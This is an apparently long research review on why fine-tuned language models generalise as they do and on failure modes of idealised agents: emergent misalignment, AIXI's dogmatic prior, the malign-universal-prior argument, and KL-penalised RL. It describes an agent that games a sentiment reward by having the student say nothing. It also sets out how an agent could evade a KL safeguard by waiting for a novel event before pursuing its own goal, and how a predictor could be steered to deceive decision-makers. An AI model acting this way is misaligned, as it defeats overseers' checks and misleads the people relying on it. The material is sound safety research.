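The general solution also fits the training data better, so training might find it without any preference for simplicity. A reader found this puzzling, because a model that is harmful about everything has no obvious advantage at giving bad medical advice. One of the team suggested that the narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that occasional failures of this test add a lot to its loss. For example, if the narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of questions and 0.001 on the other 5%, where its test fails, its average loss is about 0.45 nats. A general model that always gives the answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.36 nats.

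The reader replied that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could lean towards "yes" in doubtful cases. The team had not tested the explanation. The comparison may also underrate narrow solutions, because training under a heavy penalty might not find the best one. The return to general misalignment shows that the penalised solution was unstable, but a better narrow solution might be stable.

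In principle, a preference for simplicity can be strong enough to override a better fit. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain how with a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. For a solution u and n training examples, the posterior probability of the region around u is proportional to Z, where

−ln Z ≈ n · ℓ(u) + λ(u) · ln n.

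Here ℓ(u) is the average loss, and λ(u), the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. λ(u) is low for solutions in a broad region of good parameters. If a complex solution has an average loss 0.001 nats lower than a simple one but a λ 50 higher, the simple solution is more probable until n reaches about 670,000.

The theory describes Bayesian learning, so applying it to gradient descent is a further hypothesis. The mixtures of good and bad advice could provide a test. Five sixths of the examples gave good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned. If the general solution had a higher training loss than a narrow one on those mixtures, that would be evidence that simplicity had outweighed fit. The team planned to examine those losses but had not yet done so.

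Later studies partly support the account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate in several ways, hoping that some runs would end at a less harmful solution. No run produced a model that behaved clearly better at the same or lower training loss. This fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to reach, though all their runs may have ended at the same solution.

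*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) shows that the preference for the shorter, general rule can shift. A 32-billion-parameter model was trained on insecure code using adapters of different ranks. As the rank rose, the model wrote insecure code more often, but the share of its coherent prose answers that were misaligned fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. The proposed explanation is that a larger adapter has room for a separate mechanism for the narrow skill. A fixed preference for the shorter rule wouldn't predict this, since a larger adapter doesn't make the general rule any longer.

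### Distance as a rival predictor

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted the effects of fine-tuning without measuring simplicity. They ran the original model on the harmful training prompts and averaged its internal activations. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the model's activations were from this average. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

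The −0.73 overstates how well the method predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each model. For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, were also closer to the training data. This did not explain the result for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues used activations differently and predicted 20–50% of the variation between individual questions.

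Li and colleagues also rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping the content, for example turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The drop is hard to explain if simplicity means the length of a rule in words, because "be harmful" is just as short whether the examples are code or conversation. The network's own standard of simplicity could still explain it, but someone would have to measure that standard for each format.

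Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers as well. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. Most of this effect came from differences in response length and disappeared once the lengths matched.

### Epiplexity

Another approach is to ask which training data teach a model things that it can use elsewhere. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity for this purpose. Let X be a random dataset, and consider every program P that assigns probabilities to datasets within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

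|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ],

the length of the program plus the expected length of the data when encoded with its help. This is a two-part code with a limit on computing time. The epiplexity of X is the first part, |P*|, and represents structure. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, and represents whatever remains unpredictable.

A string of repeated 01s has low entropy and low epiplexity. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a short program that assigns every string equal probability describes them as well as any program can. The time limit matters for pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that expand a small seed into a long string. Such a string has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it looks random to an observer with limited computing time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, the string has nearly maximal entropy and almost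 no epiplexity for such an observer.

Estimating epiplexity involves training networks on the data. The faster method adds up how far the loss on each token exceeds the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 11 to 3 nats over 100 million tokens and then stays level, the sum is 400 million nats, or about 577 million bits. On random data the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. Requential coding is more rigorous but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The faster method usually gave estimates several times larger, though both methods ranked datasets similarly.

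The clearest evidence about new tasks comes from chess. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the position is harder. The position-first data had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the model trained on position-first data was much better at judging which side had the advantage.

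In another comparison, a method for selecting text during training led to higher estimated epiplexity and better results on seven tasks and two unfamiliar text collections. The experiment came from an earlier paper, and Finzi and colleagues estimated the epiplexity afterwards. Text also had higher estimated epiplexity than images, more than 99% of whose information was random detail. This fits the observation that training on text transfers more widely, but text and images differ in many other ways.

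High epiplexity is compatible with a preference for simple models. For a given dataset, the definition selects the model with the shortest total description. Epiplexity is the amount of structure in that model, which can then be compared across datasets. A network can sort red circles from blue squares by colour alone, so those labels contain little structure. If the designers mix up the colours so that only shape predicts the label, the network has to learn more. But they could not use epiplexity to predict that the first network will use colour rather than shape. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content".

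The shortest description also depends on computing power. In one experiment, networks learned to predict the final state of a row of cells after a simple rule had updated it repeatedly. With little computing power, the best networks predicted the final row directly, and their descriptions grew longer as they learned more of the patterns that tend to appear. Above a certain computing budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the description suddenly became much shorter. The best solution for the same data can therefore change with the budget, and different solutions may behave differently on unusual rows.

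### Has simplicity predicted anything in advance?

Nobody seems to have used simplicity to predict emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before the discovery was published considered the result highly unexpected. Researchers measured efficiency and stability later, and had to train both solutions first. An explanation found after the result can be correct, but this one could probably have fitted the opposite result too. If models had learned only to give bad medical advice, it would have been natural to say that the narrow rule is simpler because it changes less of the model's behaviour.

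The image experiments come closer to a prediction. A developer could find the smallest network that learns each cue separately, rank the cues by network size, and forecast which one a larger network will use when all of them work. Scimeca and colleagues observed the preferences first and explained them with complexity afterwards. The method does not depend on that order, but it requires a complete list of cues. Predicting whether training will produce scheming models is harder, because nobody can train a small network on each possible motive separately.

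For language models, a fair test would measure the description lengths of a narrow and a general solution on a new dataset, and publish a forecast before ordinary fine-tuning began. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a way to measure such lengths. It compresses adapters and records the fewest bits that preserve a given share of what fine-tuning achieved. A simple formula predicted this number well for 42 adapters on models not used to fit the formula, although this evaluation was also retrospective.

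One of its results runs against the pattern in emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on deliberately corrupted reasoning reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.6% to 23.7%, and heavily compressing the adapter raised it to 82.9%. In this case the useful part of the update was simpler than the harmful part, because it needed fewer bits.

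## What would an agent that reasons with the universal prior do?

Unlike a predictor, an agent chooses actions that affect what it later observes. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to agents by defining AIXI, which maximises expected reward under a universal prior over environments. No computer can run AIXI, and the more realistic variants remain impractical, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so any failure must come from the prior or from how AIXI uses it.

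### AIXI's decision rule

At each step t, AIXI takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of any series of percepts for a given series of actions. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t), taken over all ν.

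The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which the agent supplies. To choose its first action, an agent that plans m steps ahead uses the rule

a₁ = argmax_a₁ Σ_e₁ max_a₂ Σ_e₂ … max_a_m Σ_e_m (r₁ + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m).

The rule is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, it adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by the future's probability under ξ. Each Σ then adds up the results for every percept the environment might send, and each max selects the best action given what AIXI has seen by then. At later steps, AIXI fills in the actions and percepts that have already occurred and counts only the rewards still to come. Environments that predicted the past badly then contribute little, just as in Solomonoff induction. If the future is endless, AIXI gives later rewards less and less weight so that the total stays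 finite.

Suppose a gambling machine has two levers, and AIXI knows that the left one always pays 0.5. It assigns 30% probability to environments in which the right lever always pays 1, and 70% to environments in which it always pays 0. With one pull remaining, AIXI chooses the left lever, because the right one pays only 0.3 on average. With ten pulls remaining, pulling left every time earns 5. Trying the right lever first earns 10 if it pays 1, and 4.5 if it pays 0, since AIXI can then switch to the left lever. The average is 6.15, so AIXI tries the right lever first. In general, it explores when it expects to gain more from the information later than it loses by exploring now.

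By definition, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's when we average over environments with the weights 2^(−K(ν)). Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, and AIXI gets the maximum score because it uses the same weights as the measure. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. It learns to predict the consequences of its own actions with few errors in total. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that it generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

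### A reference machine that rules out exploration

For a predictor, a bad choice of reference machine causes a limited number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter proved that there is no such limit for AIXI. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever". Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever after the first departure from it. They then form a new mixture,

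ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight in ξ′, so it is a legitimate universal mixture.

While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, AIXI therefore remains 99% certain that any departure from π would end all reward. On a scale where 1 is the maximum reward at every step, departing is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. Pulling the left lever is worth 0.5, so AIXI never tries the right one, even if it would give a reward of 1 every time. AIXI would also stick to any other computable policy if it expected that policy to yield more than 0.01.

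In ξ′, every ordinary environment has 1/200 of its former weight, as if its program were about 8 bits longer. Leike and Hutter note that on a sequence without randomness, Solomonoff induction makes at most one wrong guess per bit of program length (a tighter limit than the one given earlier). The 8 extra bits therefore raise the limit by only 8 wrong guesses. AIXI's loss, by contrast, can be permanent, because it never takes the action that would prove its belief wrong.

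This result undermines claims that AIXI is optimal. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI perform almost the same as that policy in every environment. Depending on the reference machine, AIXI's intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy's score can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

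The dogmatic prior is contrived, because someone has to pick the policy π and build it into the reference machine. In an ordinary programming language, "like this environment, but with no reward after a departure from π" takes more bits than the environment alone, so the modified environment would not start with 99% of the weight. But nobody has found a general criterion for which reference machines are natural. Even without a contrived prior, AIXI doesn't explore enough to learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter mention two remedies, adding a separate drive to explore or making the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Both change the decision rule, so the universal prior alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

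### An agent outside its own world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running them. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, and events in that world can damage or reprogram it. AIXI's rule doesn't account for this, because every max is calculated as if the same agent will still be there to make the best choice at each later step.

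AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any environment that contains AIXI or another agent like it, and the usual guarantees about learning don't apply in such environments.

An obvious fix is to apply the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, so that the agent must explain its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It predicts the next percept from the probability of the history so far, including the action it is considering. Hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions gain weight, so those actions become evidence about the world.

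Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption in a very simple environment where each percept copies the action just taken. They showed that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive level because its mixture includes the environment that copies actions.

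The trouble arises partly because the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, since some programs stop producing output. If we divide these probabilities by their sum, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. We don't yet know whether this extends to environments with randomness. The negative result also requires an uncomputable series of actions chosen to defeat the predictor. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a series, so nobody knows whether it would fail in reasonable environments.

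Another approach enlarges the set of hypotheses with reflective oracles. Such an oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, and it avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. An agent with access to one can consider environments that contain agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent, partly because a computer can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit, although the agent still needs unlimited computation.

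Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues combined reflective oracles with self-prediction in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent has a prior over universes that include both itself and its surroundings, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Its hypotheses include the true universe (a condition known as a grain of truth) even if that universe contains other such agents, so the agents' predictions of one another converge on the truth.

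This changes how an agent should behave towards others that resemble it. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In classical game theory, a player should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If it thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability q, the expected value is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so it should cooperate if q is above 5/7, which includes the case of an exact copy, where q is 1.

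A prior that favours short descriptions encourages this kind of reasoning. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of their universe needs to include it only once, whereas two unrelated programs of that length would take 2,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under a universal prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

The agents converge on an outcome called a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts as well as possible given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, so reaching this equilibrium doesn't remove the problem with the dogmatic prior.

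### The argument that the universal prior is malign

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that intelligent beings inside some of the universal prior's hypotheses might try to manipulate whoever uses it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the fullest account of this argument. It begins with a programming language in which you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and add a command that runs it. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts some data might work indirectly, by simulating another universe.

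The argument has five premises:

1. Short programs can describe whole universes. The universal prior ignores running time, so a program can simulate a universe for as long as it likes.
2. Some of these universes contain reasoners with goals. Evolution is a simple process that could produce them in many places, and over time they could gain control of much of their universe.
3. The reasoners can work out that their universe has simple laws, and that it therefore contributes to the universal prior. They can also work out that people elsewhere might use this prior for important decisions.
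4. They can influence those decisions. A program that simulates a universe must also specify which part of it to read as output, for instance one cell of a grid at regular intervals. The reasoners identify the simplest such channels and take control of them. They then send accurate predictions of someone else's data until an important decision comes up, and change the prediction to suit their goals.
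5. Programs of this kind have enough weight to compete with the intended hypothesis, which simulates our universe and reads off the data directly.

Switching away from honest prediction adds nothing to the program's length, because the program contains only the laws of a universe and an output channel, and the reasoners come up with the switch themselves. The earlier program, "alternate for 1,000 bits, then print zeros", was longer than one that only alternates because it had to specify the switch.

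### Counting the bits

The final premise depends on a comparison of program lengths. Let P be the number of bits needed to describe the physics of our universe, and L the number needed to specify where in it to read the data. The intended hypothesis is then P + L bits long.

The rival program needs A bits for the reasoners' universe and C bits for the output channel. It doesn't mention us, but the reasoners have to decide whose data to predict. If they divided their effort among all possible streams of data in proportion to the universal prior, ours would get a share of about 2^(−(P+L)), which has the same effect as adding P + L bits to the program. They can do better by ignoring data that nobody uses for an important decision. If the streams they care about make up only a fraction 2^(−I) of the total weight, each gets a share 2^I times larger. The effective length of the rival hypothesis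 is therefore

A + C + P + L − I,

and the reasoners outweigh the intended hypothesis if I is greater than A + C.

To estimate A + C, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. The rule takes about 4 bytes in the most compact known code, a starting pattern might take 8, and the output channel 2. Nobody knows whether such a small starting pattern could lead to intelligent life, and Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

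Xu also suggests two ways for the reasoners to narrow their targets. They can concentrate on people whose reference machine makes the reasoners' universe especially simple. Xu guesses that this might be true of between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits. They can also concentrate on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand, which saves another 10. On these figures I is between 30 and 40, so the reasoners fall at least 40 bits short, and the intended hypothesis has about a trillion times their weight.

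Xu nonetheless thinks reasoners would probably control a significant part of the prior. One reason Xu gives is that anyone about to make an important decision with the universal prior has already observed at least a megabyte of information, and 1,000 bytes is very little by comparison. But the intended hypothesis and its rival both have to account for that megabyte, so it doesn't favour the reasoners.

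A better reason is the number of bits needed to locate the data. Specifying one camera-sized region of the observable universe and one second in its history takes about 340 bits. If the reasoners considered only a billion such places and moments worth targeting, they would save roughly 300 of those bits. That saving would easily cover the description of their own universe and channel if it took 100 bits, but would fall far short if it took 1,000. The intended hypothesis might also locate the data with fewer bits, for example by reading only from sensors connected to computers. The result depends on a difference of perhaps a few hundred bits between programs that nobody can write down, and changing the reference machine could easily reverse it.

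### Could the reasoners carry it out?

Even if the reasoners' programs were short enough, they might not be able or willing to use this influence. The simplest output channels start at the beginning of time, before life evolves, so the reasoners could not control the start of the output. Christiano replies that the intended hypothesis has the same problem, since it must also skip billions of years to reach our data. Specifying a late starting time needn't take many bits, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

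Simulating other universes would also take a lot of computation, which the reasoners could use for something else. Xu replies that they would have to do it only once, and could then influence many universes. Reasoners with different goals might also cancel out one another's influence. But a program's weight in the prior falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest civilisation that cares about a particular decision might have most of the influence over it.

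A more serious objection is that Solomonoff induction limits the total error of its predictions. Each time the reasoners make a false prediction and the truth comes out, their program loses weight. If the prior's user trains it on enough data first and can check every important answer afterwards, the reasoners have little opportunity to deceive. But the limit does not restrict when the errors occur, and reasoners who wait for a single irreversible decision need only one false prediction. The limit also assumes a computable source of data, and a world that reacts to the predictions of an uncomputable predictor is not computable, which is the embeddedness problem again.

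A speed prior would make the attack harder, because the reasoners' universe must run for a long time before it produces any useful predictions. However, if the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, as in Levin's Kt, even 10¹⁰⁰ steps add only about 332 bits. A hypothesis that simulates our own universe from the beginning gets a similar penalty. A speed prior would mainly favour programs that predict the data by shortcuts, without simulating a universe.

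### A defect of the prior, or correct reasoning?

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without Solomonoff induction. Suppose humanity must either go to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands, and asks a superintelligent oracle which choice the human president will approve of ten years later. The oracle reasons that advanced civilisations could easily simulate millions of oracles at moments like this one, so it is probably in a simulation. It then works out what the simulators are likely to want. If they favour the aliens, they will show the oracle an approving president only if it recommends surrender. The oracle therefore predicts approval for surrender, and the real humans who asked the question lose their territory.

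Matolcsi blames this outcome mainly on asking for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 oracles in this position are in simulations, but the real one's decision affects a million times as many resources. The real case then accounts for about 99.9% of what is at stake, so it makes sense to act as if the situation were real. This repair is convincing for people who care about what happens in the world. AIXI can't use it, because its rewards are part of its percepts and count the same whether or not they come from a simulation.

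Another reply is that there is no attack. If the best available reasoning implies that we are probably in a simulation, both we and our predictor should take this into account. Cole Wyeth, who worked on joint AIXI with Hutter, used to hold this view. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of LessWrong posts, lists his April 2025 post announcing that he had changed his mind.

A connection with embeddedness persuaded Wyeth. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a physical computer is carrying it out. Before it sees any data, it considers observations from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust as well as those from a camera on a robot. The intended hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to explain why the data come from a sensor attached to a computer. We already know that any predictor's data must come from such a sensor, so this wouldn't surprise us. The reasoners need almost no extra bits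 for this information, because they are only interested in predictors that influence decisions, so their hypothesis gets an advantage that it wouldn't have under correct reasoning.

Wyeth still has doubts about the rest of the argument. It requires the reasoners' universe to be simple, to produce a civilisation that cares about other universes, and to give that civilisation enough computing power to simulate them. Every important decision that passes without interference is also evidence against the hypothesis. Wyeth's best guess is that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

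Others think the argument is correct but unimportant. Charlie Steiner titled an August 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Matolcsi also expects that none of this will matter in the real world in the intermediate term, since there are more ordinary reasons why truthful oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on. Nobody can run the universal prior, or come close. If every atom in the observable universe could run one program per Planck time, the shortest meaningful interval in physics, for 10¹¹⁰ years, they would get through about 2⁸⁰⁰ programs, enough to cover all programs of up to about 100 bytes.

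### What it would take to affect a trained network

Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks, but several steps would need new support. In the original argument, a hypothesis can simulate a universe for as long as it needs to. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't simulate a universe in which life evolves. Training also selects for predictions the network can compute within this limit, so a short but extremely slow description has no advantage.

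A network could, however, reason about simulators without simulating them, as Matolcsi's oracle does. For this to change its answers, it would have to meet several conditions:

- It predicts its own future observations, and gives a high probability to being in a simulation.
- It can estimate what the simulators want well enough to know which answer they would reward.
- It acts on that estimate, although its training rewarded ordinary predictions about the ordinary world.
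- It does so on decisions for which its developers can't check the answer in time.

A current model might discuss the simulation hypothesis when asked, but this alone would not satisfy these conditions. A preference for short descriptions would not satisfy them either, since a network can have one without estimating what simulators want. The most direct evidence would be a model whose predictions about important decisions shift in a consistent direction when it has more reason to think it is in a simulation, while its other predictions stay accurate.

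Developers can also avoid the conditions by asking a system about the consequences of an action in the world, rather than what its own sensors will show, and by giving less weight to outcomes that matter only if the world is a simulation. They can also keep irreversible decisions away from predictors whose answers they cannot check.

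## Does keeping an agent close to an imitation of humans keep it safe?

AIXI pursues reward by any means that its prior predicts will work. Developers of language models also train with rewards, but they usually try to keep the model close to an imitation of people. A base model first learns to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to earn more reward, typically a score from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. Developers add a penalty that grows as the adjusted model moves away from the base model. The reward never captures exactly what developers want, so the penalty guards against strategies that score well but that no person would use.

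*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping an agent close to an imitation of humans can fail to keep it safe when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian one, because such an imitator never fully rules out strange behaviour in new situations.

### What the penalty does

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the training objective as

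J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where x is a text drawn from the policy π, r(x) is its reward, π₀ is the base policy, and β sets the price of departing from it. Without the second term, the best policy would produce only the text with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen partial forms of this collapse, with less fluent and less varied text, in tasks from translation to code generation.

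With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If β is 0.1, a text with a reward of 1 gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over a text with a reward of 0.5. A text that has zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

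Other measures of distance lack this last property. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any outcome. Under a limit of 0.1, an agent could shift a tenth of its probability to a plan that no human would carry out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more probable, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted human.

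A KL limit gives much weaker protection against actions that are very improbable under the base policy but not impossible. Suppose the base policy is a perfect copy of a human who would take some harmful action once in a trillion times. With a KL limit of 10 nats, an agent could still take that action with a probability of nearly 40%. The KL divergence needed to make an action likely grows only with the logarithm of its improbability under the base policy, so the safeguard works best if the base policy gives harmful actions zero probability.

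Not all language models are trained with this kind of penalty, although Cohen and colleagues write that all cutting-edge ones are. Some methods apply it indirectly. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, shifts probability from the worse of two responses to the better one, and a forum post, *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, describes it as an implicit KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, leaves the penalty out on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. The theorem below doesn't cover models trained without the penalty, and those models also lack the protection the penalty gives.

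### The same until something new happens

In practice the base policy imitates people imperfectly, because developers have only records of what people did. Cohen and colleagues consider the best imitator learnable from such records, a Solomonoff mixture ξ over all programs that might describe the human's behaviour. The agent's policy π maximises a utility function U, subject to a limit on KL(π‖ξ), its divergence from the imitator.

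Let E be an event that a program can recognise from the history, such as "the year is 2040" or "a message has arrived in a language nobody has used before". Suppose E has just happened for the first time. Let x be the history so far, and V*(x) the highest expected utility that any policy could now achieve. The theorem states that for every value v below V*(x), some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

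KL(π‖ξ) < K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits.

Here d is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The term K(u) is needed because no program can find the optimal policy exactly. A program can search for better and better plans, but it needs a target, u, at which to stop. This target is v multiplied by the probability of the history. If the history has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), a target within a factor of two of the optimum takes roughly 30 bits to write down.

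The limit covers everything the agent does from now until the end of its planning horizon, and it doesn't depend on how long that horizon is. If E and U are simple, an agent can therefore pursue U almost as well as possible over any length of time while departing from the imitation by only a small, fixed amount in total.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the human with a slightly longer one:

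1. Take any program s that describes how the human acts.
2. Build a program s′ that runs s as long as E has not happened, and pursues U afterwards. It is longer than s by at most K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits. Call this number Δ.
3. The prior weight of s′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s.
4. Up to now, s and s′ have given every recorded action the same probability. The evidence cannot change their relative weights, however much of it there is.
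5. Every s has such a partner, so the partners together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
6. All the partners now predict the same U-pursuing policy. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

Suppose the additions come to 20 bits. The partners then have at least 2⁻²⁰ of the weight, about one part in a million, and the agent can switch to pursuing U while adding at most 20 bits (13.9 nats) to its total divergence from the imitation. Over a million actions, this averages about 0.00001 nats per action. A realistic total for the additions would probably be larger, since they have to specify the event, the utility function and the target. At 300 bits, the limit on the added divergence would be 208 nats, but the agent would still incur it only once.

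The agent's penalty nearly stops growing after a few actions because the imitator treats the agent's own actions as further evidence about the human. Suppose the U-pursuing policy always takes a certain action at each step, while an ordinary human would take it once in a thousand times. The first such action adds about 10 bits to the penalty and raises the imitator's probability that the human pursues U from one in a million to one in a thousand. The second adds about 9 bits and raises that probability to nearly one half. The third adds about 1 bit and raises it to 99.9%, so later actions add almost nothing. If the penalty were measured against the real human instead, every action would add about 10 bits, and a thousand actions would add about 10,000. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator while behaving very differently from the human.

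### Why more data helps so little

Training the imitator on more human behaviour removes only some of the partner hypotheses. If the human carries on as usual once 2040 arrives, for example, that rules out "the same until 2040". But there are always other simple events still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

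The proof needs only events of the form "step T has arrived". After a trillion (10¹²) steps, step 10¹³ is still in the future, and 10¹³ takes hardly more bits to describe than 10¹², so the required complexity barely rises.

An agent can also wait for E without using up any of the KL divergence it is allowed, because the divergence adds up over time and stays at zero while the agent copies the base policy exactly. The proposition doesn't limit how long the wait might be, and the next time step with a very simple number could lie far beyond any horizon that matters. This weakens the result if such time steps are the only new events. But an agent that works in the world would also meet new people, tools and requests, many of which a short program could recognise.

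### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model, with no training beyond text prediction. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

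They first tried a fixed penalty per token. The agent ignored a low penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, and it learned nothing with a high one. So they built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

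With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The classifier rated an empty reply from the student as neutral, which earned 0.5 points. Silent exchanges are short, and the agent was rewarded for each one, so it could score more by fitting many into a conversation. If an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and earns a full point, a conversation has room for about 5 points, whereas empty exchanges of 8 tokens would earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more of them in. It used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the base model gave silence a high probability, so continuing used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all its budget moving towards the same pattern but could not establish it as firmly.

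Cohen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent with more freedom to depart from the base model.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

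They also retrained the agents on longer conversations with the same total budget. Although the budget per token was smaller, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

A policy that always does something can stay within 10 nats of the base policy only if the base policy does it at least once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) attempts. Cohen and colleagues judge it implausible, without measuring it, that one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would feature a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from the imitation of them, as the theorem predicts. But Mixtral learned from general text, not from recordings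 of lessons, and that text may contain blank forms and broken transcripts in which nothing follows a speaker's label. The base model's probability for silence could therefore be accurate for the text it learned from, rather than a sign of doubt about what teachers do.

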